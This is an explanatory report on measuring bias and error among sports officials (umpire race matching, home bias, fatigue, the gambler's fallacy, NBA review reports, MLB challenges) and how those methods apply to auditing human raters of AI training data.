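Across all games, a match raised the chance of a strike call by 0.27 percentage points, from a base of about 32%, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 12% of the time). The researchers expected umpires to act on a preference less when doing so could have bad consequences for them, so they divided the pitches by how closely others were likely to scrutinise the call. One division was by whether the ballpark had QuesTec, a camera system that MLB had installed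 in 11 of its 30 ballparks to grade umpires. An umpire who disagreed with it on more than 10% of calls risked a substandard rating.

| Measure of scrutiny | Effect of a match under low scrutiny | Effect of a match under high scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| QuesTec cameras in the park | +0.63 points | −0.35 points, not significant |
| Crowd above or below about 70% of capacity | +0.84 points | Slightly negative, not significant |
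| Whether the pitch could end the batter's turn | +0.46 points | Slightly negative, not significant |

All three effects under low scrutiny were statistically significant. An effect of 0.63 percentage points changes one call in about 160, or one call every two games for each team's pitchers.

The QuesTec comparison is the most persuasive of the three because the same umpires worked in both kinds of park. Well-attended games and important pitches differ from others in more than how closely the umpire is watched. An umpire may concentrate harder on a pitch that could end the batter's turn, and Parsons and colleagues concede that they can't separate this from fear of criticism. The whole pattern also calls for caution because the overall result was not significant, and a researcher who divides data in enough ways will eventually find a group with a clear effect. The umpires also showed no favouritism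 towards batters of their own race, although they stand much closer to the batter than to the pitcher. Parsons and colleagues suggest that this closeness may restrain umpires because it raises the risk of an argument.

Their data did not include the location of each pitch, so they could not rule out that pitchers threw worse when the umpire was of another race. In the published version of *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) report that pitchers who expect bias throw more pitches that leave the umpire little to judge, such as fastballs over the plate. If so, counting wrong calls would miss part of the harm.

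### Do the baseball results hold up?

Phil Birnbaum, who edits a statistics newsletter for the Society for American Baseball Research, objected that the single matching term assumes that every group of umpires is equally biased. In *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* (2010), he made a simplified reconstruction of the games with low attendance, where the evidence was strongest. Under that assumption, a match was worth 0.76 points, which implied that umpires had given about 2,900 extra strikes to pitchers of their own race, nearly all of them white. But he could remove the pattern just as completely by changing just over 100 calls, all made by Hispanic and black umpires on minority pitchers. Under this explanation, minority pitchers had benefited from the bias on balance.

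Birnbaum accepts that the data contain some evidence of bias, but he doesn't think they show how much there is or whom it harms. He also found that removing one minority umpire could make the result statistically insignificant. This is unsurprising, because the original study had over a million called pitches but only three Hispanic and five black umpires, compared with 85 white ones. More pitches improve the estimate of how those eight umpires call a game, but show little about whether other black or Hispanic umpires would do the same.

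Birnbaum had suggested, among other things, testing other seasons. *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (Tainsky, Mills and Winfree, 2012) did so with 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008. Simple differences in differences for each pair of groups were either close to zero or showed umpires being harsher on pitchers of their own race. However, the largest differences are based on very little data. From 2004 to 2008, black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by black pitchers. With that many pitches, chance alone typically moves the strike rate by about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the effect that Parsons and colleagues reported.

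In the regressions, umpires seemed to favour their own race, but the effect vanished once the researchers gave each pitcher a baseline. The result on monitoring appeared when each pitcher had two baselines, one for parks with QuesTec and one for parks without, and disappeared when each had only one. Using two baselines allows for pitchers changing their style under QuesTec, as Tom Glavine complained he had been forced to do. But it also leaves less data behind each baseline, a problem especially for the small groups. Because the finding depends on this choice, it is much weaker than the basketball result, which appeared in all nine versions.

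Tainsky and colleagues also examined pitch locations from 2007 and 2008. They found no sign that pitchers aimed differently when the umpire was of their own race, although the published *Strike Three* claims that they do. But the league was publishing pitch locations by then, so umpires may have felt watched in every park, and pitchers may have had less reason to adapt to the umpire's race.

### What pitch location adds

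A strike rate depends on both the umpire's decisions and the pitcher's skill. If white umpires call 32% strikes for white pitchers and 31% for black pitchers, the white pitchers may have thrown more strikes. A researcher who knows where each pitch crossed the plate can compare similar pitches and separate wrongly called strikes, which help the pitcher, from wrongly called balls, which help the batter.

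Hank Snowdon analysed about 3.4 million called pitches in or near the strike zone from 2008 to 2020 in his undergraduate thesis, *Would "Robot Umpires" Reduce Discrimination?* (2021). By his counts, umpires called a strike on 13.5% of the pitches outside the zone and a ball on 18.0% of those inside it. The table shows how those error rates changed when the umpire shared a player's race.

| | Strike called on a pitch outside the zone | Ball called on a pitch inside the zone |
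|---|---|---|
| Umpire and pitcher match | +0.32 points | −0.16 points |
| Umpire and batter match | −0.28 points | +0.32 points |

All four effects favour the player who shares the umpire's race. Baseball Prospectus, a baseball analysis site, put the total at about 18,000 calls over 13 years, but it applied each effect to every pitch in the sample, even when no player shared the umpire's race. Counting only the pitches with a match gives about 11,000 calls, or roughly 2% of the wrong calls in the sample.

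As Birnbaum had warned, the groups of umpires differed. In strikes called outside the zone, white umpires favoured white pitchers over Hispanic ones by 0.31 points, and Hispanic umpires did so by 0.65 points. Snowdon suggests that Hispanic umpires may fear appearing partial. White pitchers, or their catchers, may also make a near miss look more like a strike to any umpire. The model lacks individual baselines for pitchers and umpires, which would help to rule this out. Since about 88% of the calls came from white umpires, the matching term also largely indicates whether the pitcher is white.

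Pitch location can identify the wrong calls, but explaining them still requires comparing officials who judged similar cases. Snowdon's results also fit poorly with the idea that monitoring removes bias. Every MLB park had a tracking system throughout the period, and umpires became more accurate overall, but the effects of an umpire and player being the same race did not clearly shrink.

### Home advantage and home bias

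Home teams usually win more often than visitors, but this doesn't show that officials favour them, because the home side hasn't had to travel, knows the ground and may play better in front of its own supporters. Counting decisions has a similar problem. Nevill, Newell and Gale found in 1996 that home teams in English and Scottish football received more penalties than visitors, but home teams may also attack more, which would draw more fouls near the goal.

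A stronger test uses a decision that should not depend on how well either team plays or who is ahead. One such decision is how much time a football referee adds at the end of a match to make up for stoppages such as injuries. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast found in 2005 that referees shortened close matches when the home team was leading and lengthened them when it was behind. According to Tainsky and colleagues, this bias was larger when the home team had greater rewards at stake and when crowds were unusually large. Better play by home teams can't easily explain why referees would add less time when those teams lead and more when they trail. But visitors might waste more time protecting a lead than home teams do, which would justify some of the difference, so the ideal comparison also needs a record of how much time each match lost.

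In baseball, Snowdon controlled for where the pitch went. When the visitors were batting, umpires were 0.28 points more likely to call a strike on a pitch outside the zone and 0.20 points less likely to call a ball on a pitch inside it. Both differences favour the home team's pitcher. But Cho and Lee found no favouritism towards home batters among human umpires in Korea.

If crowds cause home bias, it should fade in empty stadiums. Pelechrinis (2022), in *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, used the NBA's published reviews of the last two minutes of close games, which classify calls as right or wrong and list violations the referees missed. (A later section discusses why the league's selection of plays for review matters.) He counted the mistakes that helped the home team and subtracted those that hurt it. He then simulated the same events with mistakes occurring at random, at the usual rate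 for each type of violation, to see how large a difference luck would produce.

| Seasons | Mistakes favouring the home team, beyond those expected by chance | Home advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 142 (statistically significant) | 2.74 |
| 2020–2022 | 9 (not significant) | 1.75 |

In the later seasons, home teams kept a clear advantage even though the reviews showed almost no bias in their favour, which supports treating home advantage and referee bias as separate questions. The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of crowds, because the later period mixes games played before the pandemic, in empty arenas and after spectators had returned. The NBA also began letting coaches challenge one call per game in the 2020 season, which may have corrected some mistakes or made referees more careful.

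Studies of the same reviews have reached different conclusions about race. Mocan and Osborne-Christensen found no racial bias in wrongly called fouls, but found that referees favoured their own race when they failed to call a foul. Pelechrinis doubted that anyone could tell which of the three referees was responsible for a missed foul. He instead used technical fouls, which often punish a player for disputing a decision and for which the game record names the referee. Referees called 0.0204 technical fouls per 48 minutes on players of the other race and 0.0182 on players of their own. He concluded that there was no bias, because a difference at least that large arose by chance in a third of his simulations. This agrees with a later study by Pope, Price and Wolfers, in which the original basketball bias had disappeared after the publicity. But the rate for players of the other race was 12%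 higher, a larger relative difference than Price and Wolfers had found for ordinary fouls. With only 5,419 technical fouls, Pelechrinis could easily have missed an effect of the original size.

### What would the same test require for raters?

To test whether raters favour answers written in their own variety of English, a developer could ask British and Indian raters to mark answers in both varieties as acceptable or not. The developer could then estimate a matching term like the one for umpires.

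The developer has to assign answers to raters at random. If raters choose their own tasks, or managers send the hardest Indian English answers to Indian raters, a difference in approval rates may come entirely from differences in the answers. A developer can do this better than a sports league, because software can randomise the assignments and even give the same answer to raters from both groups.

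The test also needs many decisions. A developer would need about 190,000, split evenly among the four combinations of rater and answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a matching effect of 0.6 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of five points would take about 2,700. Both totals assume that decisions are independent and that the approval rate is 32%, the same as the strike rate. Most rating projects could therefore find a large bias but not one as small as those in baseball. The decisions should also come from many raters in each group. If there are only three Indian raters, another 100,000 decisions from them will mostly reflect those three people's habits.

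To learn which group is wrong, not just that the two differ, the developer needs some measure of the right answer and of how hard each case is, as pitch location provides in baseball. Known-answer items can supply both if the developer writes them in matched pairs, one in British English and one in Indian English, with the same content and the same planted mistake. If a rater catches the mistake in one version but misses it in the other, the difficulty of the content can't explain the error. The two versions should go to different raters or be spread well apart, since a rater who recognises the second version will repeat the first verdict.

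## Do fatigue, stress and the order of cases change a person's decisions?

The race studies gave each official a separate baseline, which removes stable differences between officials. But one person's decisions can also vary. An umpire may call the same pitch differently in the first hour and the third, in mild weather and in extreme heat, or after a strike and after a ball. A tracking system scores every call, so researchers can compare an umpire with himself under different conditions. Ideally they also compare pitches in the same location, because an umpire who makes more mistakes late in a game may just be judging harder pitches.

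### Attention, air and heat

A home-plate umpire makes about 120 calls in three hours. Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, asked whether these calls draw on a limited stock of attention. They used about 3.2 million calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2018. To measure how much a call matters, they simulated 5 million games and worked out how far the home team's chance of winning would differ between a ball and a strike. They call this difference leverage, and it averaged 1.4 percentage points. Their regression compares calls within the same game, so the umpire, the teams and the city can't produce the result:

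correct call = β₁(leverage now) + β₂(leverage so far) + β₃(leverage expected) + inning and game effects + error

Umpires got 84% of calls right on average. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the leverage of the current call raised this by about 0.6 percentage points. A typical increase in the leverage of earlier calls in the same half-inning (one team's turn at bat) lowered it by about 0.3 points, and one in the leverage expected for the rest of the half-inning lowered it by about 0.5. Leverage from previous innings had no detectable effect, so the researchers infer that the two-minute break between half-innings restores attention. Because the game sets when these breaks happen, comparing calls before and after them doesn't mix the effect of resting with an umpire's reasons for choosing to rest.

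These results are open to doubt because the main regression does not control for where the pitch crossed the plate. Neither does the version with extra controls, which adds the ball's speed, spin and release point. Leverage, the importance of a call to the game, depends partly on the count. Batters with two strikes tend to swing at close pitches, so the pitches left for the umpire to call are more obvious. Some of the extra accuracy on important calls may therefore come from easier cases. A new half-inning also brings a different pitcher and different batters, so the cases change at the same time as the umpire gets a rest.

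The study shows little sign of ordinary tiredness. Accuracy in the third to eighth innings stayed within about 0.1 points of its second-inning level, then fell by 0.39 points in the ninth. Fatigue could explain that drop, but so could relief pitchers, who often finish games and whose pitches differ from the starters'.

Air pollution also seems to affect umpires' decisions. In *Air Quality and Error Quantity*, Archsmith, Heyes and Saberian (2018) made use of umpires' constant travel, which exposes the same person to very different air. Almost every stadium is close to a federal pollution monitor, according to the University of Maryland's *Blame the Air, Not the Ump?* (2018). One extra part per million of carbon monoxide over three hours raised the number of wrong calls by 11.5%. An extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre over 12 hours raised it by 2.6%. For an umpire who normally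 gets 14% of calls wrong, these increases would bring the error rate to 15.6% and 14.4% respectively. Ozone and nitrogen oxides had no apparent effect.

*The impact of temperature on labor quality* (Fesselmeyer, 2021) measured how heat affected baseball umpires' accuracy in 18,907 games from 2007 to 2017. Umpires were just under one percentage point less accurate in games above 95°F (35°C) than in games at 70–80°F (21–27°C), so they made about 5.5% more mistakes. On borderline pitches, accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. Umpires were also slightly less accurate in cold games than in mild ones. Monmouth University reports an accuracy of 86.3% below 50°F (10°C) and 86.6% at 70–80°F.

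Weather and pollution are better suited than time of day to testing what affects umpires' decisions, because umpires don't choose them. But heat may also change how pitchers throw. Umpires also became steadily more accurate from 2008 to 2023, according to *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB*. If the air became cleaner over the same years, a comparison that ignored the date would attribute improvements to cleaner air when they came from better feedback.

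### Leaning against the last decision

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, controlled for pitch location much more tightly. They used about 1.5 million pitches from 2008 to 2012, again called by 127 umpires, and compared those that crossed the plate in the same three-inch square. They also controlled for whether the pitch was in the strike zone, its speed and spin, the score and the count. The count matters because umpires call fewer strikes when the batter already has two, which could look like a reaction to the previous call.

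Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if the last pitch they called was a strike. When the batter didn't swing at any pitch in the sequence, they were 2.1 points less likely to call a strike after two strikes in a row than after two balls in a row. These effects are small compared with the base rate of about 30%, but they were ten to fifteen times larger on pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone than on obvious pitches.

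Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely. An umpire who expects a ball after two strikes will lean towards calling one when he is unsure. This lean was stronger after correct calls than after incorrect ones, which suggests that umpires were not making up for a harsh call. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another strike after a called strike, so they did not cause the lean either. The researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a borderline pitch looks worse because the one before it was so good.

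In an experiment in India where cases came in random order, loan officers also tended not to repeat their previous decision. In each session, they judged six old loan applications. A loan counted as good if the bank had approved it and the borrower had not defaulted. When officers earned the same payment for every approval, good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file after approving the previous one. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions, the gap was 23 points, but it shrank to 5 points when pay depended on accuracy.

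The experiment had a flaw that auditors of raters could easily repeat. Most sessions contained exactly four good files and two bad ones, so the next file had a 60% chance of being good after a good file and an 80% chance after a bad one. An officer who had worked this out would have been right to lean against the previous decision. Chen and colleagues doubt that officers did, because nobody told them about the fixed mix and they leaned least when they were paid for accuracy. Auditors can avoid this problem by drawing each test item independently, so that the correct answer to one item gives no clue to the next.

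### Three patterns that look alike

A tired or distracted person may make more random errors, shift their threshold, or rely more on the previous case. The table shows how each change would affect the decisions of a hypothetical overseer who reviews equal numbers of faulty and sound pieces of work.

| | Faulty pieces rejected | Sound pieces rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 84% | 16% | 84% |
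| More random error | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Needs more evidence to reject | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| Leans against the previous decision | 81% | 19% | 81% |
| – after approving | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| – after rejecting | 69% | 7% | 81% |

The last two patterns both give 81% accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Counting misses and false alarms separately reveals the shifted threshold, but not the dependence on the previous case. Over a whole work shift, an overseer with this dependence makes slightly more mistakes of both kinds, as would someone who had become a little less careful. The auditor can detect the dependence only by sorting decisions according to the one before.

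An auditor needs the right answer for each item, some measure of how hard it was, and the order and time of every decision. In baseball, the auditor can plot the chance of a strike call against the pitch's distance from the edge of the strike zone. More random error makes the curve less steep, and a shifted threshold moves it sideways. If umpires are influenced by their previous call, the curve for calls after a strike differs from the curve for calls after a ball. The main results on attention, pollution and heat count calls only as right or wrong, so they show that umpires became less accurate but not in which of these ways.

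### Time and order in labelling work

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets over about ten weeks. The labelling software recorded the time of every decision. Agreement between the annotators, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were labelling without much thought.

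Longer runs of identical labels are weaker evidence of careless reading than they seem. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. If the labels had come in random order, in the proportions of the finished dataset, runs would have averaged about 1.6. A late batch with fewer positive tweets would have longer runs even if everyone read carefully.

Working faster did not explain the decline in agreement. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators, who were students, also had tests and deadlines.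 People who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and talking, even if the software hides their answers from one another. The study had no independent record of the right labels, so it can't show whether the annotators became less accurate or only agreed less often.

The order of questions can have a large effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. That effect occurs between questions about the same item, but earlier items may also influence later ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the next texts lower subjectivity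 scores. The umpires leaned in the same direction, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from one person's impression.

Estimates of fatigue are also scarce. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators partly by how tired they are, but it lacked data on how quickly they tire, so its simulation relied on assumptions. One example assumes that performance drops by 2% at each threshold and treats 50 annotations as a reasonable point for tiredness to begin. Both numbers are inputs to the simulation, so they are not evidence of how quickly annotators tire.

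### Could shared strain reach the model?

Raters who spend months on distressing material might make more mistakes and also come to prefer different answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain leads raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements of raters, and its numbers are illustrations.

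Suppose that 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise choose it half the time, it wins 53% of the time (50% + 0.2 × 15 points). Hiring more raters under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't bring the rate back to 50%.

This holds even if the raters judge independently. If colleagues' judgments are also correlated, the average shift remains three points but is much harder for the developer to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The effective number of independent raters is then 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48.

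A reward model that fits the shifted choices exactly scores the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. At the ideal optimum, training then multiplies the odds of producing that answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple, though real training may fall well short of this. Checking the reward model against more choices by the same raters would not reveal the problem, because those choices contain the same shift.

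The weakest link is the first one. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare answers. Strain might also affect people differently, making some prefer warmth and others brevity, in which case much of the effect would cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. Raters prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows.
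2. In affected models, the comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. Affected models offer more validation before suggesting practical steps or outside help.
5. On prompts that fall between emotional support and a safety refusal, such models lean towards support.

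Only the first is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others concern models' answers, which could also result from a company deliberately choosing a warm style. The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of one openly available model on 200 prompts. It would check whether the measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether strain caused any difference.

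### Repeating the same items across a shift

Software can show a rater the same known-answer item at any point in a shift, whereas a baseball league can't arrange for the same pitch to be thrown in the second inning and again in the ninth.

The developer prepares a pool of faulty and sound items that resemble ordinary work. The software shows each item at a random time, early for some raters and late for others. Since everyone judges the same items at random times, the harder ones aren't concentrated at the end of the day. A regression with a baseline for each rater and each item estimates how the error rate changes with time on task. Missed faults and false alarms should be counted separately, to distinguish a shift in the threshold for calling an item faulty from an increase in random error. Randomising the preceding item also makes it possible to test whether raters tend to decide the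 opposite of what they decided last.

Showing a rater the same item twice, days or weeks apart and at random times of day, gives a more direct comparison. These repeats also help show how much of the variation in judgments comes from items, people and occasions, as a later section explains.

If raters stop whenever they feel tired, the least tired raters will judge most of the late items, and the effect of fatigue will look smaller than it is. To avoid this, the developer can assign some breaks at random and compare raters by the break they were assigned, whether or not they took it. Raters should still be free to stop early, and the developer should report how many did.

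A developer needs about 1,400 independent judgments, or 35 from each of 40 raters, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 15% between the first and second halves of a shift. Detecting a drop as small as the umpires' 0.39 points in the ninth inning would take about 280,000 judgments.

The same design can test the first prediction about strain, even though a preference has no right answer. Raters could compare two replies to a grieving user, one consoling and one practical, before or after a block of distressing material that they were due to review anyway. If strain matters as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, raters should choose the consoling reply more often after the block, while their choices on neutral prompts should stay about the same. This test would measure only changes within a shift. Measuring strain that builds up over months would require randomly assigning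 people to different kinds of work for that long, which raises an ethical problem if one kind is likely to harm them.

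## What can an audit conclude when only some decisions are checked?

Ordinary work, unlike known-answer items, has to be checked after the rater decides, and few developers have the resources to check every decision. They usually recheck the labels that look doubtful, perhaps because another rater disagreed or a program flagged them. This is selective checking: verifying only some decisions, chosen by a rule that may be related to whether they are wrong. It finds many mistakes with little effort, but the error rate among the checked decisions may be far from the rate among all decisions.

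Medical statisticians call a similar problem verification bias. Suppose doctors thoroughly examine only the people who test positive on a quick test. They will find the healthy people it wrongly flagged, but not the ill people it missed.

### How many fouls do NBA referees miss?

Pelechrinis used the NBA's Last Two Minute reports, which the league has published since March 2015. In the 2015–16 season, a game normally qualified if the teams were within five points with two minutes left. The reports also covered overtime. The league's senior officiating managers watch each play on video from several angles and decide whether the referees got it right. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, counted these verdicts for 223 games between October 2015 and January 2016. They included only contact fouls and left out "take fouls", which teams commit late in a game to stop the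 clock.

| | The league judged it a foul | The league judged it no foul |
|---|---|---|
| **Referees called a foul** | 591 correct calls | 47 incorrect calls |
| **Referees called nothing** | 170 missed calls | 1,475 correct non-calls |

The top row is complete, because the reports list every foul that the referees called. Guan and Zhou checked this against the official game records and found all 1,021 non-technical fouls from the reviewed minutes in the reports. The bottom row is selective, because the league lists a non-call only if reviewers consider it material. In practice, that has meant "more obvious or noticeable plays" and plays that people were arguing about.

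Referees called 591 of the 761 fouls in the table, which gives a hit rate, as defined earlier for overseers, of 77.7%. If the reviewers left some missed fouls out of the reports, the total would be higher but the number called would not, so referees called at most about 78% of fouls. Allowing for chance differences between games, the 95% confidence interval for this upper bound runs from 74.4% to 80.6%.

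If the reports list only a fraction κ of the missed fouls, the share called is 591 / (591 + 170/κ).

| Share of missed fouls that the reports list (κ) | Missed fouls in total | Share of fouls called |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 170 | 77.7% |
| 80% | 213 | 73.6% |
| 60% | 283 | 67.6% |
| 40% | 425 | 58.2% |
| 30% | 567 | 51.1% |

The reports can't show which row is right or provide a useful lower limit on the share of fouls that referees called. If every uncalled close encounter between opponents had been a foul, that share would be only 2.4%. Nobody believes every such encounter was a foul, but the reports alone can't rule it out.

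Selective listing distorts some statistics more than others. It doesn't affect the share of foul calls that were correct, 591 out of 638 or 92.6%, because the reports list every call. But it greatly inflates the false alarm rate, which is the share of legal plays on which referees wrongly called a foul. Counting only listed plays, that rate is 47 out of 1,522, or 3.1%. Guan and Zhou used player-tracking data to count about 24,500 close encounters in the reviewed minutes, and put the rate at about 0.2% of those that weren't fouls. Selective listing also distorts overall accuracy. The referees were right on 90.5% of the plays in the table, but if the reviewers had listed twice as many correct non-calls, that figure would have been 94.2% with no change in the refereeing.

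Comparisons between teams, like Pelechrinis's study of home bias, require only that reviewers list the same share of each side's missed fouls, even if they don't list them all. Suppose the reports showed 300 correct calls and 100 missed fouls by home players, and 300 correct calls and 70 missed fouls by visitors. Referees would seem to have called 75% of the home players' fouls and 81% of the visitors'. The gap would disappear if the reviewers were only 70% as likely to list a visitor's missed foul as a home player's. Guan and Zhou call a figure like this 70% a tipping point. It shows how uneven the reviewers would have to be to explain the result, but not whether they were uneven.

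### Testing a model on the plays that reviewers picked

Guan and Zhou also built a model that uses the players' positions just before a possible whistle to predict whether referees would call a foul. They then tested it on the listed non-calls to see whether it gave missed fouls higher scores than correct non-calls. In a random pair of one missed foul and one correct non-call, the missed foul would have the higher score 46.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

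Reviewers tend to list non-fouls that look like fouls, so this comparison used the most misleading cases. The players' positions could therefore still help indicate whether a foul occurred. Guan and Zhou simulated reviewers who listed every missed foul but only the most noticeable non-fouls. A score with no information about fouls then ranked the missed foul higher only 17% of the time, rather than 50%.

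A developer who builds a program to find wrong labels could have the same problem. If the developer tests it only on labels that raters have disputed, the correct labels in the test will be unusually hard ones, and the developer will learn little about how well the program would do on undisputed labels.

### Why the league's verdict is not a measurement

The 78% ceiling applies to fouls as the league judges them. Unlike a tracking system, the NBA's reviewers start from the referee's decision and mark it incorrect only if the video is "clear and conclusive". They also know how the game ended. Their verdicts can therefore differ from the rulebook in three ways.

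- They may accept a wrong foul call because the video is unclear. Guan and Zhou estimate that even if there were twice as many incorrect calls as the league found, the share of fouls called would fall by only one or two percentage points.
- They may record a real foul as a correct non-call for the same reason. This would also lower the share called, but the data can't show by how much.
- They may record a missed foul where the rules allowed the contact. In that case referees called a larger share of the real fouls than the reports suggest.

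Because of the last possibility, 78% is a firm upper limit only under the league's own standard. Someone who rechecks labels may also give the original rater the benefit of the doubt, which would make the rater look more accurate than they are.

### Why do players win about half of their challenges?

In baseball, the players choose which calls to check. Under MLB's new system, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and they must do so immediately. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

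Players challenge only the calls they suspect are wrong, so the 54% error rate among challenged calls can be much higher than the rate among all calls. In 2025, the season before challenges began, umpires got about 93% of calls right, by FanGraphs' count. In 2026, players challenged about 3% of the 354,722 eligible calls counted in *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026).

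The challenges alone reveal very little about the umpires' accuracy. Of the challenged calls, 5,686 were wrong and 4,871 were right, so the error rate on all eligible calls could be anything from 1.6% to 98.6%. If it was about 7%, as in 2025, umpires made some 25,000 mistakes and challenges corrected fewer than a quarter of them. This estimate is rough, since the challenge system may have changed how umpires call pitches.

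Fans and journalists nevertheless use overturn rates to grade umpires. FanSided's *How accurate are the World Series umpires?* (2026) ranked the seven umpires chosen to work behind the plate and called it "hard to even fathom" that players had overturned 60% of Dan Bellino's challenged calls, though it added that accuracy across all pitches matters most. Players won 85 of 142 challenges to Bellino's calls. If every umpire had a long-run overturn rate of 54%, about one in eleven would have a rate at least as high as Bellino's over 142 challenges by chance alone.

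More challenges would reduce the role of chance, but an umpire's rate would still depend on the players. The two umpires below are invented.

| | Umpire A | Umpire B |
|---|---|---|
| Called pitches | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong calls | 240 | 320 |
| Wrong calls that players challenged | 72 | 64 |
| Correct calls that players challenged | 48 | 64 |
| **Overturn rate** | **60%** | **50%** |
| **Error rate** | **6%** | **8%** |

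Umpire A is more accurate but has the higher overturn rate. This could happen if A's games had more cautious players, who challenge only when nearly certain. J.T. Realmuto, a catcher for Philadelphia, won 81% of his challenges in 2026. But he challenged only 27% of the calls he could have overturned, according to MLB's statistics site Baseball Savant, which rated him the least valuable challenger of any catcher.

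How sure a player needs to be depends on what is at stake. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate the runs a team would gain from overturning a call (G) and the runs it could expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer (L). If q is the chance that the umpire was wrong, a challenge is worth making when

q > L / (G + L)

Starling Marte of the Royals took an inning-ending called third strike with two runners on base. Overturning the call would have gained 0.782 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost 0.090, so he needed to be only about 10% sure the call was wrong. He didn't challenge it, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe of the Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike, but the correction gained only 0.032 runs, so the risk was justified only if he was at least 73% sure.

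Pipping-Gamón and colleagues applied this rule to 983 games from the second half of the season. Teams following it would have made 6.1 challenges per game instead of 4.6 and recovered 18.5% more runs from umpires' mistakes. Their overturn rate would have fallen from 54.7% to 43.8%. The umpires made the same calls in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from how the players use their challenges. The run gains are estimates, because correcting one call would have changed the pitches that followed.

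Actual challenges also succeed less often when more is at stake. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, up to June of that season players won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter but only 38% on a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn. Umpires may concentrate harder on such pitches, as Archsmith and colleagues argued, but players also have more reason to challenge a call when they are unsure it was wrong.

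Challenges can also give a false picture of which mistakes umpires make. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) examined wrong calls on pitches one to three inches from the edge of the zone, when the team still had a challenge left. Batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of the wrongly called strikes, while pitchers and catchers challenged 31% to 65% of the wrongly called balls. Suppose an umpire makes 100 mistakes of each kind, and players challenge 25 of the wrong strikes and 50 of the wrong balls. Someone who looked only at overturned calls would think the umpire made twice as many mistakes against pitchers as against batters.

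In baseball, cameras track every pitch whether or not anyone challenges the call, so UmpScorecards can grade umpires on all their original calls. A developer seldom has an independent record to check every label against, so an auditor has to create one for some of the labels that nobody questioned.

### How many of 10,000 labels are wrong?

Suppose raters produce 10,000 labels and a program flags 500 as doubtful. The developer rechecks all 500 and finds 200 errors. The developer also rechecks 300 labels picked at random from the other 9,500 and finds 12 errors.

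Three simple calculations give the wrong overall error rate. The 40% error rate among flagged labels is too high because the program flagged labels that looked doubtful. Dividing the 200 errors found among flagged labels by all 10,000 labels gives 2%, which is too low because it assumes that every unflagged label is correct. Pooling the two checks gives 212 errors in 800 labels, or 26.5%, which is too high because flagged labels make up most of the checks but only a twentieth of all labels.

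The developer should estimate errors separately for flagged and unflagged labels. In the random check, 12 of 300 labels, or 4%, were wrong, so the developer should expect about 380 errors among the 9,500 unflagged labels. Adding the 200 known errors brings the total to about 580, which means about 5.8% of all labels are wrong and nearly two-thirds of the errors are in unflagged labels.

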